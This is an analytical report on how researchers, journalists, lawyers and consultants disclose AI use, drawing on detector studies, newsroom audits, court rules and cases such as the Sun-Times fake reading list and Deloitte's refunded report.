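AACR has come closest to measuring whether researchers disclose AI use when required, by running a detector over manuscripts submitted under a disclosure rule. In the most widely quoted figures, which cover 7,177 manuscripts, the detector flagged AI-generated text in 36% of the abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of the submissions.

Accounts differ on when this happened. Nair, writing for the author-services company Enago, dates the manuscripts to the first half of 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with AACR's own study. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale reported that the detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) in the whole of 2024. If 36% of 7,177 abstracts had been flagged in the first half of the year, they would account for nearly 2,600 of that total, and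 the rate for the remaining abstracts would have dropped to about 3% at a time when AI use was rising fast. Unless AACR used a looser threshold for the smaller set, the 36% more probably belongs to 2025.

Whatever the year, at least 27% of submissions had a flagged abstract and no disclosure, even if everyone who disclosed was among the 36%. That means at most a quarter of the authors with flagged abstracts disclosed anything. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), a digest of a *Nature* report, similarly puts the share of authors who disclosed at less than 25%. The true share may be lower, because some of those who disclosed may have used AI for their code or figures and written the abstract themselves.

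Detector error probably does not explain the gap. When Evanko and Di Natale ran the same tool on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged 40. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 16 of 7,177 abstracts, but it flagged nearly 2,600.

The AACR figures don't measure how many of these authors did something wrong. The detector could not distinguish abstracts written by AI from those that AI had translated or edited, and authors from institutions outside the English-speaking world were more than twice as likely to be flagged. Some of them surely wrote every sentence in their own language first, so they may have broken a rule that requires disclosure of any AI use without taking credit for ideas that AI produced.

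### Computer scientists disclose more

Computer science looks quite different from medicine, where studies suggest that researchers don't disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading conferences, which matter at least as much as journals in this field, and found that 35 had disclosure policies. Most of these closely follow the policies of the field's professional societies, which have barely changed since 2023. None of the societies specifies which details a disclosure must contain.

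They then used a language model, checked against human readers, to extract the disclosures from two conferences. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and 64% of 19,525 submissions had one. EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose in the paper or in a checklist, and the figure was 40% of 3,216 accepted papers.

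| Where | How authors disclosed | Period | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals sampled by He and Bu | In the published paper | 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network | Answer at submission | 2023 to 2025 | 3.3% |
| BMJ Group | Answer at submission | 2024 | 5.7% |
| AACR | Declaration at submission | Probably 2025 | 9% |
| EMNLP | In the paper or a checklist | 2025 | 40% |
| ICLR | Section in the submitted paper | 2026 | 64% |

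These percentages don't measure compliance, because the number of authors who used AI is unknown or only estimated. Computer scientists probably use AI more than cardiologists and are less embarrassed about it. But the wide range shows that requiring creators to disclose AI use can get many of them to do so, at least where colleagues expect it and the venue provides an obvious place for it.

Most of the ICLR disclosures mentioned a use of AI that researchers think rarely needs disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while respondents thought editing a paper for readability rarely needed disclosure. They thought disclosure was more necessary when the human had done little and less necessary when the human had supervised closely.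 Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This may be because people edit with AI far more often than they generate data with it, but editing is also the easiest use to admit.

Of the same respondents, 71% wanted a disclosure to state that the authors took responsibility, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures did. One thorough statement, which explained that the model had only refined the language and that the authors took full responsibility, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspected that the papers shared authors, but the papers had none in common. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated. All 95 papers count towards the 64%, although their readers learned almost nothing about how any particular paper was produced.

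### Confusion, fear or indifference

Publishers tend to say that researchers don't disclose AI use because they are confused about the rules. In an OUP survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, even though support for disclosure was strong. The explanation has some merit, since JAMA, AACR and OUP have different disclosure rules. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), by Avi Staiman, who trains researchers in using AI, lists questions that most guidelines leave open. One is whether authors need to disclose an AI search tool when they need not disclose an ordinary one.

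Confusion explains the borderline cases better than it explains the rest. For most of the period that Perlis and colleagues studied, the JAMA Network asked authors whether they had used AI to create or edit the manuscript, or to help with either. Someone who had pasted the introduction into ChatGPT could answer that without a detailed policy. It is also easier to admit confusion in a survey than to admit having understood the rule and ignored it.

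There is also good evidence that fear deters researchers from disclosing AI use. In the OUP survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work, and some experiments on trust support that worry. Staiman regards this as the main reason for silence, because a paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and any one of them who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. His editing company has had a surge of requests to remove traces of AI from texts. These clients are hardly a random sample of researchers, but an author who was merely confused would have no reason to pay for concealment. One OUP respondent described a mix of confusion and fear, hiding all AI use because it was unclear which uses to disclose. That only makes sense if disclosing too much seemed more dangerous than disclosing nothing.

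Journals do little to reassure authors who worry about disclosing AI use. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) reviewed 15 policy documents from publishers and AI conferences and found that they rarely tell reviewers how to interpret a disclosure. At AACR, manuscripts with AI-generated text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review, regardless of where their authors worked. This doesn't prove prejudice, since weak papers may rely more on AI, but it is unlikely to encourage authors to disclose.

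Other researchers don't think disclosure is important. Only 36% of those in the OUP survey kept records of their AI use, which they would need to supply the versions and dates that JAMA now asks for. The group that OUP's analysts called "carefree casuals" is less likely to keep records and more common among senior researchers. An early-career researcher who understood the rule told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use when he could have done the task himself. Staiman adds that some authors know publishers rarely check.

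No study has properly separated these motives, and one person can easily have all of them. Fear and indifference seem more important than publishers' emphasis on clarity suggests, mainly because so few authors say yes when asked plainly whether they used AI. If confusion was the main obstacle, the task-by-task list in JAMA's new rules should raise the disclosure rate sharply within a year or so. If the rate keeps rising slowly as before, authors probably understood the question all along.

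Experts also disagree about how harshly to judge researchers who don't disclose AI use. He and Bu attribute some nondisclosure to a "cautious approach" among authors who are unsure how others will react. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call nondisclosure a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also partly blames publishers and wants them to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. Ending the exemption would remove that confusion, but it would also bring back the grammar disclosures that the JAMA Network has just decided it doesn't need.

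### What journals can do about silence

The stated penalties for nondisclosure are severe. ICMJE warns that it may require corrective action and that journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE went further when it revised its retraction advice in August 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now recommends retracting (formally withdrawing) published papers for any form of misrepresentation, and lists "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as an example alongside fraud and fictitious authorship. Some journals also set their own penalties. One policy, set out in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, allows the journal to ask for an author's prompts and outputs, and to reject or retract the paper if the author cannot produce them.

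COPE's wording, read literally, would allow a journal to retract a sound paper because its author had not mentioned using a chatbot to fix her English. If the AACR manuscripts are any guide, this could apply to more than a quarter of the manuscripts some journals receive, and no publisher will retract papers on that scale. Editors have milder options. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes an unofficial flowchart that reserves corrections for small errors that leave the conclusions intact and involve no misconduct. An editor with a credible concern but too little information can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while the journal investigates. Editors lack guidance on which of these responses fits which undisclosed uses.

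In practice, journals penalize the authors who leave obvious signs of AI use. One paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic," which reads like a chatbot's reply. No author, reviewer or editor had removed the sentence before publication. The journal later retracted the paper, according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, partly because its authors had not disclosed their suspected use of AI. The retraction notice also cited duplicated text and images. Someone who deleted the opening sentence but kept the rest of the chatbot's introduction would have run very little risk.

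The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* is one of the two journals in He and Bu's sample that allow AI without requiring disclosure. Its stated reason is that the editorial office cannot screen for AI consistently. Most journals have the same problem, but the JAMA and BMJ figures are a reason to ask for disclosure anyway. Thousands of authors disclosed their AI use to those journals, at some risk to themselves, when there was almost no chance of being caught if they hadn't.

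## In a newsroom, does the duty fall on the reporter or the publication?

Journals can leave disclosure to authors partly because authors write the page where it appears. A reporter usually can't add a note for readers herself, so she tells her editor, who decides whether to run one with the story. The publication is also more involved in the text than most journals are, since it often commissions, pays for and rewrites the work, then sells it under its own name. So a newsroom could reasonably give the duty to either the reporter or the publication.

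Often more than two parties are involved. A staff reporter or freelancer files a story, an editor cuts and checks it, and the publication prints it. Some pages arrive finished from a syndicator, a company that sells the same column, comic or feature to many newspapers. Anyone along the way can use AI, and even the reporter may not know about all of it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes a story in a small Californian paper that the study's AI detector classed as human-written, although it contained a quotation that looked AI-generated. Someone had probably sent the reporter the quotation in that form.

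### What newsrooms have written down

Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Guardian had published AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Many others followed. The guidelines overlap a good deal, but the industry has few common standards, and each newsroom judges its own breaches.

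Some newsrooms allow AI if the journalist discloses it. A policy that Russell and colleagues quote requires journalists to verify AI material before using it in their reporting. If the newsroom approves AI-assisted content for publication, the journalists must also "disclose the use of AI and its limitations to their audience". Because approval comes first, in practice the journalist has to tell an editor and then the readers. The quoted wording doesn't specify how much help makes a story "AI-assisted", which is a common difficulty.

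Other publications ban AI. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, calls generative AI unacceptable "in all circumstances" for producing text, images or sound, and its editors can fire staff who use it. King Features, a large American syndicator, has a strict policy against creating material with AI. A ban is a simple promise to readers, and it makes labels unnecessary as long as everyone obeys it. But a writer who has broken the ban can't disclose that without risking her job, so the editor is unlikely to hear about the cases that matter most.

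Russell and colleagues recommend that newsrooms publish a list that sorts AI uses into three levels. Reporters could use AI for grammar and style without disclosing it, would have to disclose summaries and deeper rewrites, and could not use it to generate whole articles. They also suggest that reporters keep notes of their AI use as they work. This would help in cases like that of the researcher who could no longer reconstruct a hundred exchanges.

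Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. A reporter who breaks the guidelines may lose her job, but if the publication breaks them, readers can do little except complain or cancel their subscriptions.

### 186,000 newspaper articles

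Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 9.1% of them. It classed a little over half of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mix of human and AI writing. The researchers also examined 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* had published since August 2022.

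| Articles, summer 2025 | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the three national papers | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the three national papers | 4.6% |

The gap between small and large papers is narrower when each newspaper counts equally, with smaller papers averaging 8.5% and very large ones 5.0%. Circulation figures were available for only about half of the papers, and most dated from 2019.

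AI use also varies by owner and subject. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* gives a rate of 20.9% for papers owned by Boone News Media and 13.4% for those owned by Advance Publications, while Russell and colleagues found less than 1% at the Hearst Corporation's papers. At Advance, Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports. Weather is easy to automate, and Advance does disclose AI use in its weather coverage. A rate that high suggests that the company, not individual reporters, decided to use AI there.

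Across the three papers, the share of opinion pieces flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. The people using AI on the opinion pages are mostly outsiders. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists were below 0.5%. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing, but Pangram's results don't show whether the contributor wrote a draft that AI improved or added a few sentences to one that AI wrote.

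Four of the paper's eight authors work for Pangram's maker, including its co-founder Bradley Emi, so the company had an interest in the results. The paper includes some checks on the detector. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly any could have involved a chatbot. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged 17,059. On a sample of 1,000 articles, half of them flagged, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result for about 98.4% of those Pangram had labeled human but only 78.4% of those it had labeled AI. Russell and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to mixed texts. The overall findings are therefore fairly reliable, though a flag on a single article does not prove how it was written.

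### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see whether readers were told about the AI. Seven articles (3.5%) disclosed it. The first version of the study, from October 2025, covered 100 articles, and five (5%) disclosed AI use. The revised text of the paper reports the larger sample, but the abstract published in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, still gives the earlier figures (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026). With samples of this size, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

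The paper also reports that 94% of publishers "did not disclose AI use". This figure comes from a search for AI policies on the newspapers' websites, not a check for a second label from the publisher. Twelve newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it and 186 had none. Both newspapers with bans were in the sample because Pangram had flagged one of their articles, though the detector may have been wrong or flagged someone else's words in a quotation.

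These numbers are worse than those for most of the journals, but He and Bu mostly studied journals that required disclosure, whereas most of these reporters worked for papers with no such public rule. Some may have told their editors, who didn't pass it on to readers. Others may only have had AI tidy their sentences, since about 43% of all the flagged articles were mixed. The audit shows fairly clearly that readers seldom learn of AI use, but it can't show whether the reporter or the publication kept it from them.

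Readers have a practical reason to want disclosure, since AI-generated articles may be less reliable. Russell and colleagues checked the claims in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labeled AI-generated and five of those labeled human-written. Smaller papers may both use more AI and have fewer fact-checkers, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

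### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Ten of the 15 books on its reading list did not exist, though they were attributed to real authors. One of them, Min Jin Lee, said publicly that she had not written a novel called *Nightshade Market*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same supplement three days earlier.

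Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago, wrote the list for King Features. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reported that he used AI for the research and did not check its output. It was not clear who at King Features was supposed to edit his material. King Features sold the supplement to the newspapers, and nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, reviewed it. The company told the news site 404 Media that it had not traditionally reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). The *Inquirer*'s publisher said that its newsroom had no part in making syndicated features either.

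The *Sun-Times* trusted King Features because it was part of Hearst, King Features trusted its freelancer, and the freelancer trusted the AI. Each had a reason to think someone else had checked the work. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* quotes an email in which Buscaglia wrote that the paper trusted the content it bought and that he had betrayed that trust.

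Buscaglia apologised at once and took all the blame. The *Sun-Times* was slower. Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* reports that readers mocked the paper's first response and that it soon posted an apology. Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, published a longer one on 29 May. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* quotes her as still noting in it that the supplement "wasn’t our actual work". The journalists' union at the paper was angry that the supplement had appeared alongside its members' reporting without their knowledge. Both newspapers removed it from their digital editions.

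The only reported sanction fell on the freelancer. King Features ended its relationship with him for failing to disclose his use of AI, which is an odd way to put it because the company did not allow AI-created material. If he had disclosed it when he submitted the list, he would presumably have lost the commission. Even without disclosure, an editor could have discovered the fake novels by searching for a few of the titles.

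The *Sun-Times* didn't know about the AI because it had chosen to print 64 pages that nobody on its staff had read. It behaved like a distributor, but readers saw the supplement inside a newspaper and reasonably assumed that the paper had acted as the publisher.

### When management brings in the AI

Politico's management introduced AI, and the journalists objected. Their union, the PEN Guild, represents about 260 people at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. It had negotiated a contract that required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, a chance to bargain over them and human oversight of what they did. AI products also had to meet the same editorial guidelines as human journalists, according to *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*.

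Politico launched two AI products without following these terms. One covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for subscribers to Politico Pro, its professional service. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and then went to arbitration, where an outside arbitrator decides whether an employer has broken the contract. On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union on both notice and oversight. In May 2026, the company agreed to close both products, as the union announced in *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

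This took 21 months, but it is one of the few cases in which anyone has forced a news organisation to keep a promise about AI. The contract worked where a website policy might have failed, because the union could take the company to arbitration and the company couldn't change the terms on its own.

The notice clause protects readers only indirectly. It requires the publication to tell its journalists about AI, and they may then insist on better checks or a label, but they could also bargain for job security without asking for a label. Readers take no part in those negotiations. The Politico case also reverses the usual assumption that reporters know more than the publication about how AI was used. A reporter there could not have disclosed a product that she first heard of when it appeared on the site.

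Sometimes there is no reporter, so the duty can fall only on the publication. Russell and colleagues found an outlet called the Argonaut whose articles were all AI-generated and published under the names of invented journalists. In 2023, *Sports Illustrated* was caught publishing product reviews by writers who did not exist.

### New York's labelling bill

In June 2026, the New York State Legislature passed the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, which would require news organisations to label AI content. It applies to news content that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI and accessible in New York. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, says the label would have to be conspicuous and appear at the top of a page, image or video,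 while audio would have to start with a spoken announcement. The state's attorney general could demand records, fine an outlet $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and ask a court to stop publication.

The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that the bill's first version had separate sections on telling news workers about AI, overseeing the systems and protecting jobs. Legislators removed these sections and kept the label for the public, so the bill would give journalists none of the rights that Politico's staff had won by contract.

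A second change, which may matter more, exempts content from labeling if it is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright law protects works that contain AI material if a human contributed enough of the authorship, so an edited article with several AI paragraphs would often qualify. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* concludes that the bill may have little practical effect, because nearly everything the association's members broadcast is eligible. R Street fears that editors would have to decide an uncertain question of copyright law for every article, and would either label everything or stop using AI.

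Both oppose the bill, and both could be right about different stories. An article a reporter wrote with a chatbot's help would rarely need a label, while a fully automated weather report probably would. The difficult cases are in between, where "substantially" has no definition either. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who otherwise sympathises with calls for regulation, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether polishing grammar would be acceptable and research would not. The EU uses a different exemption for published text, based on human review and editorial responsibility.

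The constitutional objection is more serious. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the state may require disclosures in advertising but has much less power over what a newspaper prints. He considers the label less neutral than it looks, because it singles out one technology during a public debate about it. He also worries that court orders halting publication could open the way to political censorship. A bill limited to fines would reduce that risk.

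As of 1 October, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on the bill. She has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it, and if she signs, it takes effect 60 days later. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that the bill had passed almost unanimously, but Hochul objected that it applied to all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work. That veto is a poor guide to what she will do with the news bill, because the news bill is narrower but regulates speech that American courts protect especially strongly.

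### Can a publication answer for AI it did not know about?

The rules discussed so far give the duty to different people.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper policy quoted by Russell and colleagues | Journalists tell their audience, once the newsroom approves | That AI was used, and its limitations |
| The Michigan Daily's ban | Nobody, since staff may not produce content with AI | Nothing |
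| Politico's union contract | Management tells the union 60 days before launch | Nothing under the notice clause |
| New York's bill | The news organisation tells the public | That AI substantially created the content |

The argument for holding the publication responsible is that it hires the writers, edits their work, earns money from it and controls what appears on the page. Many readers would struggle to name the author of the last article they read, but they know which newspaper published it and where to complain.

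The broadcasters' association makes the best case against holding the publication responsible. Under New York's bill, a local station that runs a report from a national or foreign news service could be liable even if it didn't know AI was involved. It could also be penalized for a missing label when the report is accurate. R Street adds that national outlets can afford compliance staff and small ones can't. That cost is real, but Russell and colleagues found that AI use was highest at smaller papers, so exempting them would leave many of the readers who most need the label without it.

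A publication has a weaker excuse for not knowing about AI use when it could have asked. The *Sun-Times* could have required King Features, in its contract, to state whether AI was used in a supplement, and King Features could have asked Buscaglia the same question. Russell and colleagues propose this for opinion pages, with guest writers submitting a statement about AI along with their article. The journals' experience suggests that asking produces many more disclosures than a policy on a website, though plenty of people will still answer falsely.

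If the law or the newsroom made only the writer responsible for disclosure, a publication would benefit from not asking about AI use. It could run cheap syndicated pages without checking how they were made, then dismiss a freelancer whenever readers noticed a problem. Making the publication responsible to readers removes that benefit, but it works only if writers must also answer their editors truthfully. A newspaper that asked a clear question and was lied to has a good defence against the charge of hiding AI use, though it would still have to correct errors such as invented books.

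In the tram feature, then, the freelancer owes the magazine an honest account of the two paragraphs, and the magazine owes the commuter whatever disclosure those paragraphs require. The magazine bears all the responsibility for the illustration, because its own art desk made it. Responsibility is harder to assign to the local station, which may have ten minutes to decide whether to run an agency report and no editor free to ring the agency. The agency is better placed to attach a statement once, for all its customers. The station could then fairly be blamed for removing it.

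## What must lawyers and consultants tell courts and clients?

A judge who reads a brief knows which lawyer signed it, and a client knows whose advice it is paying for. If the work is bad, the lawyer may be fined or lose her licence, and the consultant may lose the fee. AI disclosure in these professions is mainly gatekeeper disclosure. Some courts consider a signature enough and don't ask about AI, while others also want a declaration about its use.

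### Canada's first-paragraph rule

The Federal Court of Canada introduced a declaration rule in December 2023. The court's current text, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to disclose this in the document's first paragraph. They can do so in one sentence that lists the paragraphs concerned. The rule applies when AI's role is like a co-author's. No declaration is necessary if AI only suggests changes, and a person considers them and makes them by hand.

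Lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, but people who represent themselves do not have the same professional duties. The court thought it unfair to impose a special AI rule only on people who represent themselves, so it applied the rule to lawyers too. It also promised not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration.

In November 2024 the court posted videos explaining the rule. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, reports Justice Alan Diner's examples. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare doing so, even if she then checks that the cases exist. She must also declare an AI translation, but not a grammar checker or legal research software.

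Hardly anyone has complied with the rule. Paul Crampton, then chief justice, counted "only three or four" declarations among almost 28,000 filings in 2024, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. He suggested that people weren't using AI, didn't know about the rule or were ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe. If even 1% of the filings contained AI-generated text, about 280 needed a declaration, and at most four had one. Crampton also noticed that when speakers at legal conferences asked who used AI, more than half the room raised their hands, although some may have used it only for tasks that need no declaration. The medical journals with higher disclosure rates ask every author about AI in a submission form, whereas this court relies on lawyers to remember to add a declaration.

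In June 2025, Canada's Federal Court for the first time made a lawyer personally pay costs over undisclosed AI use. He had cited two cases that did not exist, and he admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. The associate judge called AI "a perfectly valid tool" but treated the delay as an attempt to mislead the court, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The lawyer had to pay C$100. Chief Justice Crampton threatened larger awards and contempt proceedings in an interview with Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. But the court had discovered the AI use through the fake citations, so a lawyer who generated a whole brief with AI and checked every case in it would break the same disclosure rule with little risk of being caught.

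### The court that said no

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered and rejected a rule that would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. According to Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher versus Experian Information Solutions*, the court received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already require lawyers to submit accurate information, and concluded that those rules were enough to deter misuse. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court warned lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence.

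Jennifer Walker Elrod, the chief judge, gave this account in an order sanctioning a lawyer whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and mentioned AI only when the court asked her directly. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, and Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have reduced the penalty. Lawyers in the Fifth Circuit therefore need not volunteer their AI use but must be honest about it if a judge asks. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has held that such questions do not violate attorney-client privilege, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

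Elrod concedes that invented citations are becoming more common and cites a database that listed 239 cases involving American lawyers by February 2026. This increase doesn't show that a declaration rule would have worked better. The Northern District of Texas, a trial court within the Fifth Circuit, has required lawyers since September 2024 to disclose generative AI on the first page of a brief, but one of the recent fabrication cases Elrod lists comes from that district.

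### Arguments and evidence

Most Canadian courts have not followed the Federal Court in requiring disclosure. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 82 of the 249 had rules or guidance on AI and only 19 required disclosure. Ontario requires every written argument to include a certificate that the authorities cited are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI.

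Two recent texts from outside Canada treat legal arguments and evidence differently. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (Civil Justice Council, 2026) is an interim report from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (Mortimer, 2026) comes from the chief justice of the Federal Court of Australia.

| Court | Legal arguments | Evidence |
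|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph | The same, though experts disclose AI in their methodology |
| Fifth Circuit | No declaration; lawyers must check what they file | No special rule |
| Federal Court of Australia | The person responsible confirms accuracy, and discloses AI use if the court asks | Disclose AI that analysed material a witness relies on, made images or recordings, or could affect how the court uses the evidence |
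| England and Wales (proposed) | A named lawyer takes responsibility | Declare that AI did not generate a trial witness's statement; experts explain their AI use |

The Civil Justice Council wants lawyers to declare that they have not used AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a trial witness said. It makes sense to treat witness statements differently from case citations because a judge can look up a case but has no such way to check a witness's memory. Many journals consider rephrasing harmless language help, but in a witness statement it could turn "I think the tram was moving" into "the tram was moving", and the judge would not know the witness had been unsure.

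The council doubts that requiring a declaration of AI use in pleadings and written arguments would be worth the trouble. The council would have to decide which uses count while AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, and its own working group disagreed about research tools. It also expects declarations to lead to more questions and delays. According to the law firm Weightmans, most respondents to its consultation thought existing duties were sufficient for lawyers' drafting. The final report is due later in 2026.

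### What a client needs to know

Suppose the magazine sends the tram feature to an outside lawyer before publication and asks whether it defames the company that would build the line. She pastes the article into a public chatbot, which writes an opinion in a few minutes. She spends 40 minutes checking the cases it cites, all of which are real, and changes a few sentences. She bills four hours because the job used to take that long.

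The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since each state regulates its own lawyers, and it does not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI. A lawyer must answer if a client asks, and must follow any terms about AI in the client's contract. In some situations she must also raise the subject herself, and the magazine's lawyer has arguably faced three of them.

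The first concerns confidentiality. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from its users' input, because the information could later reach other people. The client has to understand the particular risk, so a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A private system reduces the danger but may not remove it. Mortimer warns that even with a closed tool, lawyers can breach their obligations if they later use its output for a different purpose.

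A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for time she spent, including time instructing the tool and reviewing its output. The magazine's lawyer worked for less than an hour, so she could not charge for four even if she told the magazine about the chatbot. Disclosure matters more with a fixed fee, because the client never sees the hours. The opinion suggests that it may be unreasonable to charge the same fixed fee for work that AI has made much faster, and lawyers should discuss AI with clients when it affects whether a fee is reasonable.

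A lawyer should also consult the client when AI output will influence an important decision. Suppose a magazine asks a libel lawyer whether to publish an article, and she reads a chatbot's answer and finds it plausible. The magazine thinks it is getting her judgment but may be getting the chatbot's, and even she might struggle to tell which. The magazine would want to know that she started from the chatbot's answer.

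### Deloitte and the missing books

Consultants have no equivalent of a state bar, so their duty to disclose AI use depends largely on contracts and company policy. In December 2024, Australia's employment department gave the consulting firm Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

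Deloitte had disclosed some of its AI use. It proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, and it set out the risks and obtained the department's consent. At the end of the project, however, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. These later uses, which Deloitte described as "publishing related tasks" in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), produced the errors.

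A researcher named Rudge, not the department, found the errors in the report, and in August a journalist sent the department a list of them. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed they did not exist, and a journal article attributed to another academic that also appeared to be invented. It also contained fabricated quotations from a federal judge, according to Fortune (2025).

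Deloitte told the finance department on 2 September that it had informed its client of the nature and cause of the errors, but the client disagreed. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to generative AI. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or roughly 22% of the original contract value. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its Australian chief executive apologised and accepted that staff had not followed proper review processes.

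The revised report discloses AI use. But Deloitte's covering letter mentions only a new methodology note about the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved from the start. It mentions no disclosure of the AI that shortened the case summary and completed the citations. A reader who relied on that note would suspect the code analysis rather than the summary and citations.

Australian government contracts have since become stricter. Deloitte had won the work through a panel of approved management advisers, and the government plans to make suppliers on that panel disclose any intended AI use when they quote for a job, according to the Oberon Review. Suppliers will also remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Where the client has consented to AI, new contract templates described by the Department of Finance limit suppliers to approved systems and require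 them to check the output and keep detailed records.

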